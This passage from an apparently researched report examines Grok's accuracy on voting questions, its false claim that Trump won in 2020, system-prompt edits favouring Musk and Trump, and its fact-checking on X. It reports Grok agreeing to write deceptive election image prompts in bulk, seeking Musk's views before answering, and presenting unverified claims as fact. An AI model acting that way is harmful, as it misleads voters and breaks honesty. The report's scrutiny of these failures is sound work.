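Search alone could have reversed the order. When Suzgun and colleagues switched it off, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. In the June study, only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, probably because the model had relied on its training. If Grok searched the web for the Scottish questions and ChatGPT often didn't, Grok would have had a large advantage. This explanation is a guess, and none of the four studies was designed to separate these causes.

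The June study is the best guide to how reliably Grok answers American voters' questions about procedure, because it checked answers to such questions against each state's rules. It suggests that Grok gave a fully reliable answer about two-thirds of the time.

### The November 2026 midterms

The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were studying what chatbots told voters. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, reported that they said it was too early for definite conclusions about accuracy or bias, but that Berinsky thought it was clear people should be wary of treating AI as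 a neutral source. If answers vary by user, tests that use a blank account, as the June study did, may miss mistakes that only some people see.

No false answer from Grok about voting procedure is known to have spread during the midterms as its list of nine states did in 2024. The best-documented errors are the outdated Arizona and Pennsylvania rules Grok gave researchers five months before the vote. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that Grok made no other errors, because most chatbot answers reach only one person. Minnesota's officials learned of the 2024 error because people shared it and others asked for fact-checks.

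Grok may also have fallen further behind its competitors by November. Anchor Change reported in *Voters are using AI to fact-check* that ChatGPT was due to start using voting information from Democracy Works that autumn. De la Fuente and colleagues cautioned that their June results might not fully reflect such partnerships at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### When a voting rule becomes news within hours

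None of these tests reproduces the situation of July 2024, when users asked Grok whether a new candidate still had time to get on the ballot (Taipei Times, 2024). To answer correctly, Grok had to connect an event a few hours old with little-known ballot deadlines.

The BBC news test comes closest to the ballot case in timing, since its questions were about stories usually less than a day old. Grok's 95% score shows that it could often find a fresh fact when a major news organisation had reported it. But each question came with five possible answers, which users' questions normally don't. On one day in April, the researchers also asked their questions without the options, and Grok's score fell from 92.7% to about 79%. In the main test, over 70% of all the chatbots' errors came from finding the wrong source or no useful one. On 21 July 2024, a search of X for ballot deadlines could easily have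 turned up a false post before an official correction.

Suzgun and colleagues also changed details in some questions so that they rested on a false premise. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on sound questions scored 19% to 70% on the altered ones. Of the results, this is the most worrying sign that the 2024 error could happen again, because a user who asked Grok which states' deadlines had passed was already assuming that some had. Grok's perfect score on the June study's leading questions is only limited reassurance, because the claims in those questions had circulated for years.

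From February 2026, staff at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact routinely put claims they were checking to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models. They did this just before publishing their own articles, so the chatbots could not rely on Full Fact's answer. Grok wrongly said that an AI-generated image of burning ambulances showed a real scene from an arson attack in London that March.

Models can also keep giving outdated voting rules long after the rules change. Pennsylvania's ruling on undated ballots was about ten months old when all six models gave the old rule in June 2026, and Arizona had changed its signature deadline in time for the 2024 election.

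## Has Grok spread or favoured false political claims?

Grok has repeated false political claims, most notably in November 2025, when it told X users that Donald Trump had won the 2020 presidential election. In tests the following year, it consistently rejected such claims. Critics also accuse Grok of making deceptive election material on request and of serving Musk's politics. These charges are separate, because a chatbot can refute a conspiracy theory in conversation and still draw a picture that supports it, and it can do either without instruction from its owner.

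### The 2020 election

Grok told a user on X, "I believe Donald Trump won the 2020 election," according to Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine. As evidence, it cited unexplained jumps in the vote count, gaps in the record of who had handled mail ballots, and partial audits. Biden won the election by 306 electoral votes to 232. Georgia, one of the disputed states, counted its presidential ballots three times, once by hand, and Biden won every count.

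NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, first reported these answers in its newsletter. The number of such answers is unknown, so they may have been a few isolated replies or part of a larger pattern. Grok later said that Biden had won. xAI answered press enquiries with an apparently automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". The only explanation came from Grok itself, and it deserves little weight because a chatbot asked about its own mistake simply generates another plausible answer.

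Another complaint that month came from the election-protection organiser Raelyn Roberson. In Pressing Issues' *How Grok’s Demons Are Already Haunting the 2026 Election* (2026), she said that Grok had repeated conspiracy theories about elections and, on Election Day 2025, had given someone a guide to committing voter fraud. She gave no figures for how often Grok did this. Roberson campaigns against election disinformation, and her interviewer works for the advocacy group Free Press.

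The Brennan Center's tests, published in August 2026, had much better results. Its researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories and asked the major chatbots about massive voter fraud, rigged machines and fake ballots dumped after the polls closed. They took some of their material from X, including questions users had asked Grok there. Norden told Hendrix that every chatbot disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning. He had expected worse because earlier studies had found that chatbots tend to end up agreeing with users who push them.

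However, half of all the chatbots' answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. About a third had a factual error, and about a third had broken links or misleading citations. Norden gave no separate figures for Grok. An answer could correctly deny that machines had switched votes but misdate an audit or link to a page that didn't exist. Norden worried that such mistakes would undermine the rebuttals.

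Likewise, in the June test by de la Fuente and colleagues, no model affirmed the false claims in leading questions more than 4% of the time.

### Why the tests and the November answers differ

xAI had released newer models by the time of the 2026 tests, and it may have corrected the fault. Outsiders have trouble checking this. Full Fact pointed out that it could not tell which version of a chatbot people were using in apps or online.

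Grok also works differently on X than in a private chat. It replies inside a public thread, where the surrounding posts can influence its answer, and xAI gives it a separate system prompt. A researcher who opens a new conversation may therefore get different answers from a user who tags Grok beneath a string of posts about stolen votes. But in July 2026, after Trump had given a primetime address, the conservative commentator David J. Freeman demanded that Grok accept that the 2020 election "was stolen", and Grok refused. Raw Story's *MAGA pundit implodes debating Grok about Trump* (2026) put Grok's line "Speeches don't rewrite certified history" in its headline.

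Chance matters too, because Grok can give different answers to the same question. If it endorsed a false claim once in every 1,000 replies, a test of 100 questions would have about a 90% chance of finding none. Over a million replies, the same rate would produce about 1,000 false answers, and users would take screenshots of some of them. A test that finds no false claims can therefore be consistent with screenshots that show them, though nobody has established Grok's true rate.

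The age of the claim probably matters most. The Brennan Center's theories, like the June study's leading questions, were old and familiar. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) instead tested 11 chatbots, including Grok, in January 2026 on ten false claims then spreading online. Together the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Norden found some comfort in how new election rumours usually reuse old themes, such as untrustworthy mail ballots. That should help a chatbot doubt a new rumour, even without the local facts to disprove it.

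### Election images and other deceptive material

In August 2024, about a week before X added the election notice, a new version of Grok gave subscribers an image generator. Fortune (2024) reported that people used it to flood X with fake images of candidates, including Harris and Trump. *Grok AI* (2024), from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, found that Grok could easily generate misleading images about the election.

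The notice did nothing about fake pictures of candidates, because the people who make them aren't looking for information and the people who later see them never see the notice.

Two years later, the Brennan Center tested whether chatbots would help produce deceptive election material on a large scale. All gave some help with making it convincing. When the researchers asked for a large batch of prompts (written instructions for image generators and similar tools), most refused and only Grok agreed. It warned that some of the material could lead to civil unrest, but noted that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity.

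Norden guessed that the remark came from Grok's published system prompt, which listed forbidden activities such as helping to build a nuclear bomb but did not include election disinformation. In a later run, Grok still wrote the prompts but without the remark, so the omission may not have been the whole explanation.

Grok was less unusual in the last step, making the images. The researchers got at least some deceptive media from every tool they gave the prompts to. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that an October retest of six image generators found significant improvement at only one company, and that two had made convincing fakes easier to create. The article names Meta AI and Gemini among the tools, but not Grok.

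These tests measured what the tools would do when researchers asked, not how many fakes people made with Grok during the midterms or whether the fakes changed anyone's vote. Grok would write prompts in bulk, which matters because somebody who wants a hundred different fakes no longer has to think of them.

### How a system prompt can change political answers

The model receives the system prompt before the user's question and generates its answer from both. xAI can change Grok's answers for everyone by editing a few lines of this prompt, without retraining the model. The prompt can specify which sources to ignore, how to treat disputed claims and what tone to take. If it includes an instruction to disregard criticism of a particular politician, Grok may omit that criticism even when it appears in search results, and the user can't tell that anything is missing.

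FitzGerald, of Queensland University of Technology, and her colleagues questioned several chatbots about conspiracy theories and found that Grok's Fun Mode, a setting meant for entertainment, performed worst. It rarely engaged seriously with a topic and called conspiracy theories "a more entertaining answer".

In November 2024, a user named Gary Koepnick asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok replied that its owner, Elon Musk, was "one of the most significant spreaders" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk's AI turns on him*). It added that the definition of misinformation was somewhat subjective and that many other people and bots also spread it. The answer rested on unnamed "analyses, social media sentiment, and reports", so it is poor evidence about Musk, though it does suggest that xAI was not then reliably suppressing criticism of him.

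In February 2025, users who got Grok 3 to display its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction was real. He said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had added it without approval, and that xAI had since removed it. Critics inferred that the company was protecting its owner. No public evidence shows that Musk ordered the change, but even by Babuschkin's account, a single employee could alter Grok's answers about Musk and Trump without anyone else's agreement.

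Early that year, Musk promoted Grok's hostility to the press by posting a screenshot in which Grok 3 called the technology news site The Information "garbage" and praised X as the place to find unfiltered news. When NBC News tried to reproduce the answer, Grok repeatedly described the site as "well-regarded", according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). A single screenshot, whether favourable or embarrassing to Musk, is therefore weak evidence of the answers other users were getting.

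### The published prompts and "politically incorrect" answers

On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt used on X, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but did not name the person. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often made similar claims, so critics suspected he was involved. xAI's statement neither confirmed nor ruled this out. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, listed the episode among Grok's errors, along with "potential biases reflecting the views of xAI".

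After this incident, xAI promised stricter review of changes and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This let outsiders such as Norden's team compare Grok's behaviour with its written instructions. But the published prompts do not show how xAI trained the model or chose its sources, and readers have to trust that they match the ones in use.

In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" when it said that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. He said he was working on it. In early July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Another line told it to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased.

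On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, some of them praising Hitler. Many critics blamed the line about politically incorrect claims in Grok's published prompt, which xAI removed. The company's apology gave a somewhat different cause, a code change that was live for 16 hours and gave the version of Grok on X old instructions to be blunt, not to be afraid of offending the politically correct and to match the tone of users' posts. By xAI's account, these instructions led Grok to repeat extremist views. It is less clear how much the line in the published prompt contributed.

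That month, users also noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. xAI acknowledged this and explained that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that it should find out what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis. Because Grok had favoured its owner's views without any known instruction to do so, reading the system prompt would not have exposed the problem.

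### Truth-seeking and the bias of other chatbots

Musk presents such changes as corrections. He says he wants Grok to seek the truth, and he argues that rival chatbots have absorbed a left-wing bias from the press and their makers. Forum AI's tests give some support to his claim that rivals are biased, since their slanted answers on elections mostly leaned left.

But a rival's bias doesn't make Grok's answers true. An instruction to distrust the media can help Grok avoid repeating false reports, but it can also lead Grok to reject accurate ones unless it has other good evidence to tell them apart. If it turns to posts on X, it may replace an edited source with an unedited one. The fact-checking expert Tommaso Canetta told the German broadcaster DW that a chatbot's answers depend on its "diet" of sources, and that there was a clear danger of political control over Grok's, given Musk's support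 for Trump.

The evidence partly supports this concern. xAI has confirmed that Grok was given instructions that favoured Musk and Trump, pushed a political topic into unrelated conversations and encouraged politically incorrect answers. It withdrew each of them after public attention. Musk has shown that he wants different political answers from Grok, but he hasn't always got them. No published instruction has required Grok to say that Trump won in 2020, and its refusal to say so to Freeman suggests that Musk doesn't completely control its answers.

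### Grok as a fact-checker on X

X users can tag Grok beneath a post to ask whether it is true. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted 447,083 posts tagging the bot to request fact-checks between March and September 2025, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined a broader sample of 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that politics was the most common subject, at 38%. Most of Grok's replies reached small audiences.

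Renault and colleagues also compared Grok 3 with three professional fact-checkers on 188 posts. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*). The two rates are close, which suggests that many of the posts in this small set were hard to judge. Grok's disagreements with the fact-checkers therefore don't mean that it was wrong about 42% of the posts.

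Wack and Warren collected a 10% sample of certain kinds of fact-check requests to Grok from January and February 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true, and 52.0% of those about politics and government. A second AI system, from Perplexity, agreed with about four in five of Grok's verdicts in a subsample. This is only moderately reassuring, because two AI systems can rely on the same mistaken source.

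Grok had a large advantage in speed, with half of its replies appearing within 59 seconds. X's other means of correction is Community Notes, in which users write notes on posts and X displays a note if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. When a post displayed a note, it typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, and only 2.7% of the political posts in the sample displayed one. But Grok's answers were often hard to check. Only 30.4% named a source or included a link, while most referred vaguely to reports or searches.

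In October 2025, Grok repeated a false claim from a draft Community Note that X never approved. The television network MSNBC had posted a video of a large protest in Boston, and a user drafted a note saying that the footage dated from 2017, when it was in fact new. According to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, Grok cited the draft, told users that MSNBC had misled its viewers, and amplified the claim to politicians including Senator Ted Cruz. CJR (2025) instead traced Cruz's post, which he later deleted, to screenshots of the draft note. It is therefore uncertain how much Grok contributed to the claim's spread, but it presented an unverified claim from X as fact, as it apparently had with the list of nine states in 2024.

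By 26 October 2026, NewsGuard had found 32 false claims about the midterm elections, which appeared 432 times across 12 platforms, EconoTimes reported. X accounted for 57% of the appearances, and 17 of the claims had started there. Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false election claims NewsGuard examined on X, including some that Musk had promoted, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Will Oremus of The Atlantic, quoted in Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026), predicted that many claims of rigged results would start on X.

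With so few notes on display, users who doubted a post had more reason to ask Grok. Grok may also have contributed to the shortage. According to Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok began answering on X than expected from earlier trends. Renault and colleagues also noticed a decline, but said their data did not show that Grok had caused it.

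No known study measured how accurately Grok judged claims about the midterms on X. Its good results on old conspiracy theories suggest that it could have corrected many familiar rumours. Images would have been harder, because the Brennan Center found that all the chatbots it tested were poor at recognising AI-generated pictures, including ones they had made themselves. Some users may have received no answer, because by October 2026 X was limiting Grok's replies to Premium subscribers at times of high demand, which probably included election night.
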